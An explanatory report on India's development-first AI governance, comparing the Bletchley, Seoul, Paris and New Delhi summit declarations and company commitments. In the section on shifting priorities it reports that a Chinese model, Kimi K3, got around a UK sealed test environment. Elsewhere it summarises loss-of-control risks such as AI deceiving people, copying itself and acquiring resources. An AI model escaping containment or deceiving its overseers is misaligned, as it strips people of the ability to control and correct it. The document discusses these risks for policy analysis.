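# Development-first AI governance in India and the Global South, and its challenge to catastrophic-risk norms

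## What catastrophic-risk norms are and how they were set before New Delhi

Development-first AI governance is the position that national rules and international agreements on AI should first secure access, inclusion and economic benefit for poorer countries, and should handle risk within that aim. India is its best-known advocate, and many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America hold some version of it. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's ministry of electronics and IT, explained the motive in September 2025, saying that AI is probably the last chance these countries have to grow rich before their populations grow old. Trisha Ray reported his remarks for the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington.

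The development-first position competes for attention with a set of agreements that began in 2023, in which states and companies promised to guard against the worst harms that frontier AI might cause. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, make them. Because the definition is relative, a model that falls a year behind the leaders is no longer at the frontier, even though it is as capable as before.

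Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to serious harm on a global scale. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) uses a similar definition from the older literature on global catastrophes, a risk that could seriously damage human wellbeing across the world. The usual examples are biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and people can no longer stop or correct it.

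The Global South is a loose political grouping of developing and emerging countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Abungu and her co-authors include Singapore alongside India and Brazil, though it is far richer than either.

### Testing, thresholds and action

A catastrophic-risk norm is a shared expectation, usually voluntary, about how developers and states will address catastrophic risks from AI. Under such a norm, developers set a threshold for dangerous capabilities in advance, test their models against it, and commit to act if a model crosses it.

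Suppose a company, before releasing a new model, asks biologists to test whether it can give an untrained person real help towards making a pathogen. The company has already set a threshold by announcing that such help would be intolerable. If the model provides it, the company has to add safeguards until it no longer does, or withhold the model if no safeguard works. The tests, the threshold and the required response depend on each other. For example, without the threshold, nobody would have to act on a worrying test result, and a company under commercial pressure could decide afterwards that the result was acceptable.

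Governments took much of this design from practices developers were already discussing. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (October 2023) describes responsible capability scaling, in which a company assesses risk as its models grow, sets thresholds in advance, ties safeguards to each threshold, and is prepared to pause development or deployment if those safeguards are not in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent evaluator METR, found the same basic structure in three companies' policies. All three included conditions for halting and tests designed to draw out a model's full capabilities, since a weak test would miss the dangerous ones.

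### Bletchley and Seoul

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The countries included the United States and China, as well as India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The participants accepted that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or failures of control. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, including by testing them.

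The Bletchley Declaration set a weak norm. It encouraged testing but included no threshold and no duty to stop. The governments promised one another to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies that could differ with national circumstances. They also welcomed "development-orientated approaches" that could help poorer countries build AI capacity. Development was therefore on the agenda from the start, though safety was much more prominent, so the common account that the summits began with only safety and added development later is only partly right.

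According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a smaller group met on the second day. Leaders of ten countries and the EU discussed with executives of the main Western AI companies how governments and developers should work together on testing. Neither India nor China was included. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) describe the outcome as an agreement on state-led testing of new models before deployment. Britain, the United States, Singapore and others set up AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test models and study their risks.

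The second summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced several texts that accounts of the summit often confuse. The leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration of the AI Seoul Summit (2024), was endorsed by the same ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing session at Bletchley, but not by India. The declaration treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as goals that depend on each other, and calls for more safety institutes and an international network to link them.

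India did join the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which ministers issued at the AI Seoul Summit the following day. The 27 countries that joined also include Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. China and Brazil, which had both signed at Bletchley, did not join.

The ministers were far more specific than the Bletchley governments had been. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it was able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and to have proposals ready before the next summit in Paris. The UK government's *New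 commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first time that countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

The companies' promises went further still. Sixteen of them signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the British and South Korean governments announced, and here all the parts of the norm appear together. The signers undertook to:

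- assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and watch how close their models come to them;
- explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds;
- follow a stated process if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it at all.

Each company also committed to publishing a safety framework by the Paris summit. Nine of the sixteen were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. One, Zhipu.ai, was Chinese, and two, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, were Emirati. No Indian company signed, though more organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page on the commitments.

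The companies choose their own thresholds with input from "trusted actors", and the only governments they name in that role are their "home governments", those of the countries where they are headquartered. This gives the US government a recognised channel for input. Governments of countries without a frontier developer, such as Kenya or India, have no equivalent claim to be heard on the thresholds, even though their citizens might use the model or suffer from its misuse.

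*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety frameworks of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would score 54%, three times the median, which implies that the median framework scored about 18%. The scores depend on the paper's own criteria, which were evidently demanding, but strict marking does not seem to explain the gap between the median and the best existing practice. Any argument that a broader agenda later diluted the catastrophic-risk norm has to take into account that companies' commitments were already rather weak.

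### Paris and the two refusals

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists as priorities wider access to AI, openness and trust, innovation without market concentration, the future of work, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not add to them. The statement does not use the words "frontier" or "catastrophic", and it does not include the shared thresholds that ministers had hoped to have in draft by then. The only specific risk the signatories promised to keep working on was the threat to information integrity.

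Singh and colleagues counted references to safety in the declarations and found 15 for Bletchley, 14 for Seoul and six for Paris. The measure is crude (one of the six is in the name of the Bletchley summit), but it agrees with a reading of the texts. Krishnamurthy (2025), writing from an Indian perspective in *AI Action Summit*, also reported that the Paris summit had sidelined discussion of AI risks.

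The list of signatories that the French presidency issued on the day has 57 states, excluding a duplicate entry for Estonia. India and China signed. Britain, which wanted more on risk, and the United States, which wanted less, did not. Singh and colleagues report that Britain found the statement unclear on global governance and too weak on national security. They infer from the US vice president's speech that the American government wanted governments to talk more about opportunity and thought Europe's heavy regulation would hold innovation back.

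| Text | States that joined | India | China | US and UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 and the EU | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Bletchley testing session, November 2023 | 10 and the EU | No | No | Both |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 and the EU | No | No | Both |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 and the EU | Yes | No | Both |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 57, the European Commission and the African Union Commission | Yes | Yes | Neither |

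India's record of signing these texts is better than its reputation among safety advocates might suggest. Singh and colleagues list India as a notable omission at Seoul, but it was missing only from the leaders' declaration. India signed every text that had a wide membership and missed the two that came from the same group of ten countries and the EU. Because the group was the same both times, it is more likely that the hosts had settled on an inner circle than that India considered the texts and turned them down, though the lists alone cannot prove this. In May 2024 India also signed a text covering weapons, deception and self-copying AI that China did not sign.

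### Shifting priorities in London, Washington and Beijing

The AI powers had no settled agreement to put catastrophic risk first before the later argument with the Global South over development. Three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers announced that the institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, insisted that its work would not change.

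He seems to have been broadly right about catastrophic risk. In August 2026 the institute was still testing whether models could be contained, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around one of its sealed test environments (Reuters, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, The Straits Times, 2026).

The United States made a deeper change on 3 June 2025, when its AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs the new centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The examples do not include loss of control, which American ministers had recognised as a severe risk at Seoul a year earlier. The statement also directs the centre to guard American technology against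 burdensome regulation by foreign governments. The centre would still test for some catastrophic risks, but the US government resisted letting other countries set the rules.

China moved the other way, at least on paper. It did not join the Seoul ministerial statement, but in September 2024 a Chinese standards body issued a safety framework that included a loss-of-control scenario, in which future AI acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that the framework's second version had more detail on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed "circuit breakers" to shut a system down in an emergency. The framework is not binding, and in their judgement China still gave development more weight than risk.

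TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) calls the promotion of AI innovation and development the first priority, and in the same paragraph calls for active study of consensus norms on catastrophic AI risks. It also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, possibly beyond what people can foresee or control. China, one of the two leading AI powers, thus holds something close to a development-first position and also wants catastrophic-risk norms.

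Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) in December 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw distinctive similarities to the Seoul commitments and hoped that the two might converge. They overlap on testing, because the Chinese signers agreed to have specialists attack their models before release to find weaknesses. They overlap less on thresholds, where the Chinese signers promised only to define "realistic safety risk baselines". The signers did not make the strongest commitment in the Seoul text, which is to withhold a model that proves too dangerous.

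In any case, practice lagged behind the norms. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese signatories to the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by mid-2025, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese regulators still focused mainly on politically sensitive content, and much less on catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

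The great majority of research on preventing an AI catastrophe nonetheless concerned the United States, China and Europe, as Abungu, Malonza and Adan warned within weeks of Bletchley. They observed that this work rested on the assumption that countries of the Global South could play only a marginal part. As one sign of this, they cited a hiring round in which Open Philanthropy, then by far the field's largest funder, preferred policy candidates who specialised in the US, the EU, the UK or China.

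They thought the assumption was wrong for technical as well as diplomatic reasons. A country's domestic rules start to matter for catastrophic risk if it builds supercomputers that can train very capable models, or if it hosts data centres that foreign developers rent to train them. India had deployed 18 supercomputers under a national programme when they wrote. A country's rules also matter if its workers supply the human ratings that developers use to train models how to behave, or if people there alter models that others have released openly.

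The last of these looks the most pressing today. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and Chinese companies have since released many of them. Even China's 2025 framework warns, as Sheehan and Singer note, that such models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The thresholds in the Seoul commitments apply only to the companies that signed them. Whether any rule binds a person who removes a model's safeguards after release depends on the law of the country where that person lives.

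## The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026

India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the first of these summits hosted by a Global South country. Prime Minister Narendra Modi had announced it in Paris a year earlier. According to Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, he presented it as a chance to make the priorities of developing economies central to the talks.

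The New Delhi Declaration drew far more support than any earlier AI summit text. By the end of April 2026 it had 92 endorsements, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists as 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Reports from February give lower totals because states kept joining after the summit closed. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 88 for 21 February and 91 for 24 February. The list includes the United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris, as well as China, Israel and Iran, and Russia and Ukraine. Governments with such deep disagreements could all sign because the declaration commits them to almost nothing and omits most of the wording likely to divide them.

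### Three sutras and seven chakras

The organisers gave Sanskrit names to the parts of the programme and called its three guiding principles "sutras". *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), published on 8 February by the Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, explained them. "People" stood for AI that protects rights, widens access to services and spreads its benefits fairly. "Planet" stood for energy-efficient systems and uses of AI that help with climate change, and "Progress" for innovation, training and economic growth.

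Seven working groups, called "chakras", turned these principles into proposals between October 2025 and January 2026, with more than 100 countries taking part. An Indian official or academic chaired each group, usually with other countries as co-chairs. The co-chairs Abraham lists are seven developing countries, including Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, and four rich ones, but not the United States or China.

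| Working group | Purpose | Main product | Verb in the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI Resources | Fairer access to computing power, data and models | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "take note of" |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | Spreading applications with measurable results | Global AI Impact Commons | "take note of" |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Transparency, accountability and shared safeguards | Trusted AI Commons | "recognize the development of" |
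| Science | Wider participation in AI-based research | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "take note of" |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | AI that suits diverse communities | A platform for exchanging practices | "take note of the development of" |
| Human Capital | Training, and help for workers whose jobs change | Reskilling principles and a workforce playbook | "take note of" |
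| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | AI that uses fewer resources | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook | "recognize" (principles), "take note of" (playbook) |

Safety had been the main subject of the Bletchley summit, but in New Delhi it was the focus of only one of seven groups. Abhishek Singh, who ran the government's IndiaAI Mission and was one of the summit's lead organisers, defended this change in an interview for Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much*, just before the summit opened. He insisted that the safety of frontier models was still on the agenda, but thought the conversation had moved on from Bletchley because "over the last two years, the worst has not come true".

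Two quiet years are weak evidence about models that become more capable every few months. The week before, as Transformer pointed out, Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, had the more practical worry that a summit with seven priorities would achieve less than a summit with one or two.

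### What the endorsers agreed to

The declaration has fewer than a thousand words before the list of endorsers: a preamble, a short part for each working group and a conclusion. How far it binds anyone depends on its verbs. In diplomatic drafting, governments that "take note of" a document acknowledge that it exists without approving it, while governments that "recognize" something accept that it is true or important. Neither verb commits them to act. The endorsers "take note" six times and "recognize" seven times. The word "voluntary" appears ten times and "non-binding" three times.

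The preamble opens with the belief that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits. It also says that the participants "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity. This is the closest the declaration comes to a plain commitment, and even this is qualified by a reference to respecting national sovereignty.

In the part on AI resources, the endorsers accept that countries need good infrastructure and affordable connections before they can use AI, and that cheaper access to AI resources matters for all countries. In the part on economic growth, they describe open-source applications as one way to spread AI across sectors, though only "where appropriate".

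Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", the declaration recognises the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policy frameworks that leave room for innovation. It adds that it "remains important" to understand the potential security aspects better, but does not name any of them.

On science, the endorsers acknowledge that removing structural barriers to research infrastructure would help, but they do not specify which barriers or who should remove them. On social empowerment, they recognise the value of working together and take note of an exchange platform that did not yet have a name. On human capital, they list kinds of training, from general AI literacy to courses for public officials, and encourage countries to cooperate on them.

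In the part on resilience, the endorsers underscore the importance of energy-efficient AI and then recognise that a set of voluntary principles "would guide us", which reads more like a forecast than a decision to follow them.

The declaration's strongest wording comes in its conclusion, where the governments "remain committed", but only to "advancing our shared aspirations". They look forward to turning these into concrete actions.

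The declaration does not entitle Kenya to computing power or oblige the United States to pay for any. It sets no deadline, budget or reporting duty, and a government could endorse it and do nothing without breaking it.

The New Delhi declaration is not legally binding, like the earlier summit texts, and is less detailed than they were. Anyone could check whether the Seoul ministers had met their deadline for proposals on risk thresholds, but nothing in the New Delhi text allows a similar check.

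### The Charter and the Global AI Impact Commons

Any practical value the declaration has lies mostly in the separate projects it mentions. One is the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists as its own document. The declaration describes the charter as a voluntary framework to promote access to foundational AI resources, support innovation that suits local needs and make national AI ecosystems more resilient.

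It rests on the view that computing power, data and the means to deploy models are concentrated in a few countries, and that other countries will remain customers until this changes. Kavita Bhatia, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, and Anurag Deb, a government adviser, wrote that wider access would let developing nations go from "AI takers" to "AI makers", as reported in The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology*.

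Only 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the Charter, according to Singh and colleagues at Carnegie India. At least 67 of the declaration's 92 endorsers therefore took note of the Charter without endorsing it, which shows how little "take note" commits an endorser to. It also suggests that support for spreading AI resources was much weaker than the total of 92 implies, although some governments may not have got round to endorsing a second text.

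The Global AI Impact Commons is an online library of AI projects that have already helped a particular group, such as farmers, patients or students. Each entry follows a standard format that covers the project's results, its partners, and the money, technology and staff it needed. A health ministry could look up a diagnostic tool that worked in another country with similarly overstretched clinics and see what it would take to copy it.

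Singh and colleagues give the example of Adalat AI, a system used in Indian courtrooms. According to its entry, the system has succeeded partly because it needs only modest resources and partly because India shares a common-law tradition with some African countries. Courts there are now trying it out.

Carnegie India helped build the library, so its account is not neutral, but it is frank about the weaknesses. The Commons needs a permanent institution to run it, steady funding, and people to check and update entries. Singh and colleagues would also like it to include failures. This seems the most important point, because a ministry that reads only success stories cannot tell how often a kind of project works.

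Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, raised a different objection, to the word "commons". They argued that a commons needs rules that return value to contributors and give them a say in how others use the material. Without such rules, they argued, poor countries could pay to build open datasets and tools that large AI companies then use for free. They expected the declaration to be symbolic at best.

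### A text settled before the summit

Negotiators had finished the declaration before the delegations arrived. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a working paper for member states dated 10 February, contains the "revised" declaration. The final version is dated nine days later and differs only in copy-editing. "Complimentarily" became "complementarity", "work to fostering" became "work to foster", and a list of names replaced the placeholders at the end. The revised text already contained every "take note" and "voluntary" in the final version. On 13 February, a Council note circulated the same wording for the European Commission to endorse on the EU's behalf.

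Nothing said on stage in New Delhi, then, changed the declaration. The organisers were expected to publish it on Friday 20 February, but Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) reported that it had not appeared by Saturday afternoon. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, had said on Friday that more than 70 signatories had joined and that he hoped to pass 80. Because the wording had not changed from the early draft, the organisers were probably still collecting signatures.

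DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's account, reports that negotiators softened parts of the declaration under outside pressure. A planned "AI Safety Commons" became the Trusted AI Commons, and "inclusivity", a central theme of Modi's speech, does not appear in the text.

The headings changed in the same direction. On 8 February the Indian press office still called two of the working groups "Safe and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment". In the draft that circulated in Brussels two days later, the matching headings are "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment". The press office's descriptions of the groups also include the words "equitable", "climate" and "sustainability", none of which appear in the declaration.

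This pattern closely matches American objections, as the US speech at the summit shows, but DGA Group does not identify who applied the pressure. The EU had its own reservations and reportedly declined to support some of the summit's projects because it thought they duplicated work at the UN. It still endorsed the declaration, in which it only took note of those projects.

### Counting the word "safety"

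Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley text, 14 in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. The New Delhi Declaration also doesn't contain the word "risk". It states instead that "advancing secure, trustworthy and robust AI is foundational to building trust" and to getting the most social and economic benefit from AI.

"Secure", "robust" and "trustworthy" do not mean the same thing as "safe". A secure system resists attack and theft, a robust one keeps working in unusual conditions, and a trustworthy one deserves people's reliance on it. A model could be all three for its paying customers and still give one of them real help with a biological weapon. The British and American testing bodies now define "security" to include that danger, but the declaration does not define the term. Loss of control fits even less easily under the word. The stated reason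 for wanting secure AI has also changed. At Bletchley it was to prevent serious harm, and now it is to build public trust and thereby increase adoption.

Abraham made a rival count of the summit documents and got 82, 38, six and none. He included "safe" as well as "safety", and for the first two summits he seems to have counted more than the main declaration. By his method, safety language fell by 93% between Bletchley and Paris, and by Singh and colleagues' it fell by 60%, so the steepness of the decline depends heavily on what one chooses to count. The zero at the end does not. (Abraham also records no words beginning with "open", although the declaration mentions open-source applications, so such tallies need checking against the text.)

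The word "safe" does not appear in the declaration, though one of the seven working groups had it in its name. The omission is unlikely to be accidental in a text of this length that devotes a part to that group's subject.

However, a count is a poor measure of how strong a commitment was. The Bletchley Declaration scored highest but set no threshold. A count also misses work done under another name. For instance, the Trusted AI Commons is a collection of tools and benchmarks for testing AI, much as its old name suggested, and the official list of outcomes includes a document on child safety.

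The declaration does not identify a single harm that AI might cause, or call for anyone to test a model before release. Singh and colleagues interpret its new vocabulary as India broadening the earlier focus on safety to include security. That is hard to accept, because security threats were already central at Bletchley. DGA Group found that weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control came up often at side events in New Delhi, but hardly at all in the public discussions among political and industry leaders.

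### Why the United States and Britain signed

In Paris, US vice president JD Vance had warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The US position was the same a year later. "We totally reject global governance of AI," said Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and led the American delegation, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that serve as excuses for bureaucratic control, and complained of a "general atmosphere of fear" at the UN's talks on AI.

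Yet the United States endorsed the declaration. The simplest explanation is that the final text contained nothing its negotiators would refuse. It respects national sovereignty and national laws, and favours voluntary measures led by industry. It omits market concentration, a priority in Paris, and on the environment the endorsers say only that AI's demands are growing and that energy-efficient systems are important. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) takes a similar view, that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies.

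The US government also had technology to sell. Kratsios devoted much of his speech to AI sovereignty, which usually means a country's ability to run and govern the AI it depends on without being at the mercy of another state or company. He defined it as "owning and using best-in-class technology" for the benefit of one's people. He argued that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country, and that those that waited for it would fall behind. Instead, he said, they should buy the best components now while their own companies catch up.

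He then announced that several US agencies and a new World Bank fund would finance imports of American AI, that Peace Corps volunteers would help put it to use, and that a National Champions Initiative would fit partner countries' own companies into the American package. "They build it; it's yours," he said of American infrastructure firms. He also reminded his hosts that President Trump had repealed export rules that had placed India in a second tier of partners. Alongside the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains.

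Kratsios's position overlaps with the development-first one. He argued that policy built around safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy, and many officials in those countries would agree. But his version of sovereignty leaves out dependence. A government that owns a data centre full of American chips still relies on American companies for replacements and updates, and on American officials for permission to import them. Bhatia and Deb wanted developing countries to become makers of AI, while the American offer would at first make them better-equipped buyers. Whether it led any further would depend on how much their own companies learned from it.

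Britain's signature is harder to explain. Twycross (2025), a minister replying to a question from the House of Lords, confirmed in July 2025 that Britain's objections in Paris had been about global governance and national security. Both objections apply more strongly to the New Delhi text, which contains no proposals on global governance and describes no recognisable security threat, though by Abraham's count the word "security" appears in it twice and not at all in the Paris statement.

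The British government does not seem to have published its reasons for signing. It may have judged that refusing would be conspicuous once the United States had agreed, and would offend India for no gain, since the text committed Britain to nothing. If so, the reasons it gave for not signing in Paris were probably incomplete.

### Companies, civil society and the public

Some of the sharpest criticism of the summit came from people with little attachment to the Bletchley agenda. *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026), an AI Now Institute essay written a month before the summit opened, argued that voluntary pledges give an illusion of progress while companies carry on as before. It added that the pledges from earlier summits covered a narrow band of future risks and dealt much less with labour, competition and children's safety. The second day of each summit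 had been set aside for closed talks between governments and industry, with hardly anyone from civil society present.

Their main argument was about whether "democratization" would in practice spread control over computing power and data, or mean that more people use the products of the same few companies. They feared the second, because governments across the Global South were already advertising their populations to AI companies as a route to growth.

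Their best evidence is India's digital payments system. The government promoted it as open public infrastructure and an alternative to Big Tech, but Google Pay and the Walmart-owned PhonePe now dominate it. This does not prove that AI will go the same way, but it shows that an open design alone does not stop a few companies from controlling a market.

Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, reached a similar verdict after the event. Chief executives of major technology companies appeared on the fourth day, while civil society groups were left out of the main discussions. The only all-women panel, which raised some of these criticisms, was held in a distant room as the last session of the last day. The dates overlapped with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. Alanoca and Okolo warned that when governments build on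 closed systems they cannot audit, sovereignty becomes a marketing opportunity for the seller.

The organisers responded that they had opened the summit to the public. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, described this as a deliberate effort to democratise the summit, according to Brookings. It was the first in the series that people could attend without an invitation. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, welcomed the open attendance but objected to the treatment of civil society. The latest attendance figure, from April 2026, is about 600,000, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley. Accounts from February and March give a figure of 300,000, but DGA Group's figure counts registered delegates.

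The reply is fair about who could attend, but the critics were asking who set the agenda. Negotiators had finished the declaration by 10 February, so an engineering student who visited the exhibition in the third week of the month could not have changed it.

The same is true of the chief executives, however. There is good evidence that companies dominated the stage, and they and their Indian partners used the occasion to announce more than $200 billion of investment, but there is much weaker evidence that they shaped the declaration. The phrase that suits them best, about industry-led voluntary measures, is also what the US government wanted, and governments negotiated the text.

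## What companies and safety bodies agreed at the New Delhi summit

AI developers made promises in a separate document, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced on 19 February 2026. Thirteen developers signed it, according to Singh and colleagues. *The Big Picture* (2026), a review of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, names eleven of them: seven North American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four Indian developers (BharatGen, Gnani.ai, Sarvam AI and Soket).

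The signers promised to publish data on how people use AI and improve testing in languages and cultures that developers tend to neglect. They did not promise to set risk thresholds or hold back dangerous models.

### Usage data and language testing

Under the usage-data pledge, the companies will analyse how people use their systems and publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. A company might report, for example, what share of its users in Kenya ask for help with programming, without revealing anyone's conversation. The pledge is meant to help governments understand how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. Kumar (2026) reported in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* that companies can share the data directly or through international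 projects.

Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission had wanted this pledge before the summit. He told Transformer that governments with usage data could adjust their training programmes, and he had in mind data like Anthropic's, which was already public. Microsoft was also already reporting on AI's spread. Two days before the announcement, in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*, its executives Smith and Crampton (2026) described plans to contribute usage data from its cloud service and from GitHub, its code-sharing site, to a World Bank index. At least two signers were therefore promising something they already did. The pledge would add more if all thirteen signers published figures that outsiders could compare, but it does not seem to set a common format.

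Under the language-testing pledge, the companies will evaluate their models more rigorously in underrepresented languages and cultural settings, especially in the Global South. Kumar reports that they will work together on flexible tools and benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models). Some summaries list four commitments because of Vaishnaw's speech, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). He introduced two commitments but then read out four, and the last two were variations on language testing.

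The organisers deliberately kept the commitments light. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras who chaired the summit's working group on safety, explained this in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), a Carnegie India interview from June. He had met little resistance from companies, but the commitments required few guarantees from them. Two companies, which he did not name, still declined to sign.

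### How the promises compare with Seoul's

The Seoul commitments of 2024 concern the same kind of company and are also voluntary, but the duties hardly overlap.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Severe risks from frontier models | How people use AI, and how well it works across languages and cultures |
| Testing | For severe risks, before deployment | In underrepresented languages and cultural settings |
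| Thresholds | Each company sets its own | None |
| Duty to act on a bad result | Follow a stated process and, in the extreme, withhold the model | None |
| Publication | A safety framework, by the Paris summit | Usage findings, by the Geneva summit |
| Who checks | No independent body | No independent body |

The Seoul signers also agreed to have specialists attack their models to find weaknesses, and to protect the models' weights from theft, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and someone who stole them could run the model without its maker's safeguards. The New Delhi signers made no similar promises.

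Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, observed that the commitments made no overt mention of the earlier summits' work on AI risks. They did not cancel that work, so the New Delhi pledges add to those that all seven North American companies had already made at Seoul. The four Indian developers were not among the sixteen original Seoul signers, and the agreement they have now joined contains no commitments on catastrophic risk. This matters little while their models trail well behind the frontier, but it would matter more if India caught up, as it hopes to.

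People who work on AI safety had mixed reactions. In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan (2026) that any commitments were a good sign and that he hoped they would begin a process leading to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it had reached the official outcome.

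### Who checks, and what has come out so far

The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through existing channels such as the G7-backed Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework. The OECD describes the framework as a voluntary way for organisations to disclose how they govern AI and manage its risks (*Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, 2026). Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first round of reports and found that companies benefited from writing them, both internally and in their dealings with others. These benefits are a reason to expect more reports, but self-reporting is not the same as outside verification.

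Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), from civil society and academic groups, call for that outside check in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*. They welcomed the language-testing pledge as a big step, but said it could still become a box-ticking exercise. They call for evaluators who are independent of the companies, and for companies to stop threatening researchers who test models in good faith. Some companies already give researchers access, but they choose which researchers get it. They also want companies that test their own models to publish detailed results regularly and tell the communities they consulted what has improved.

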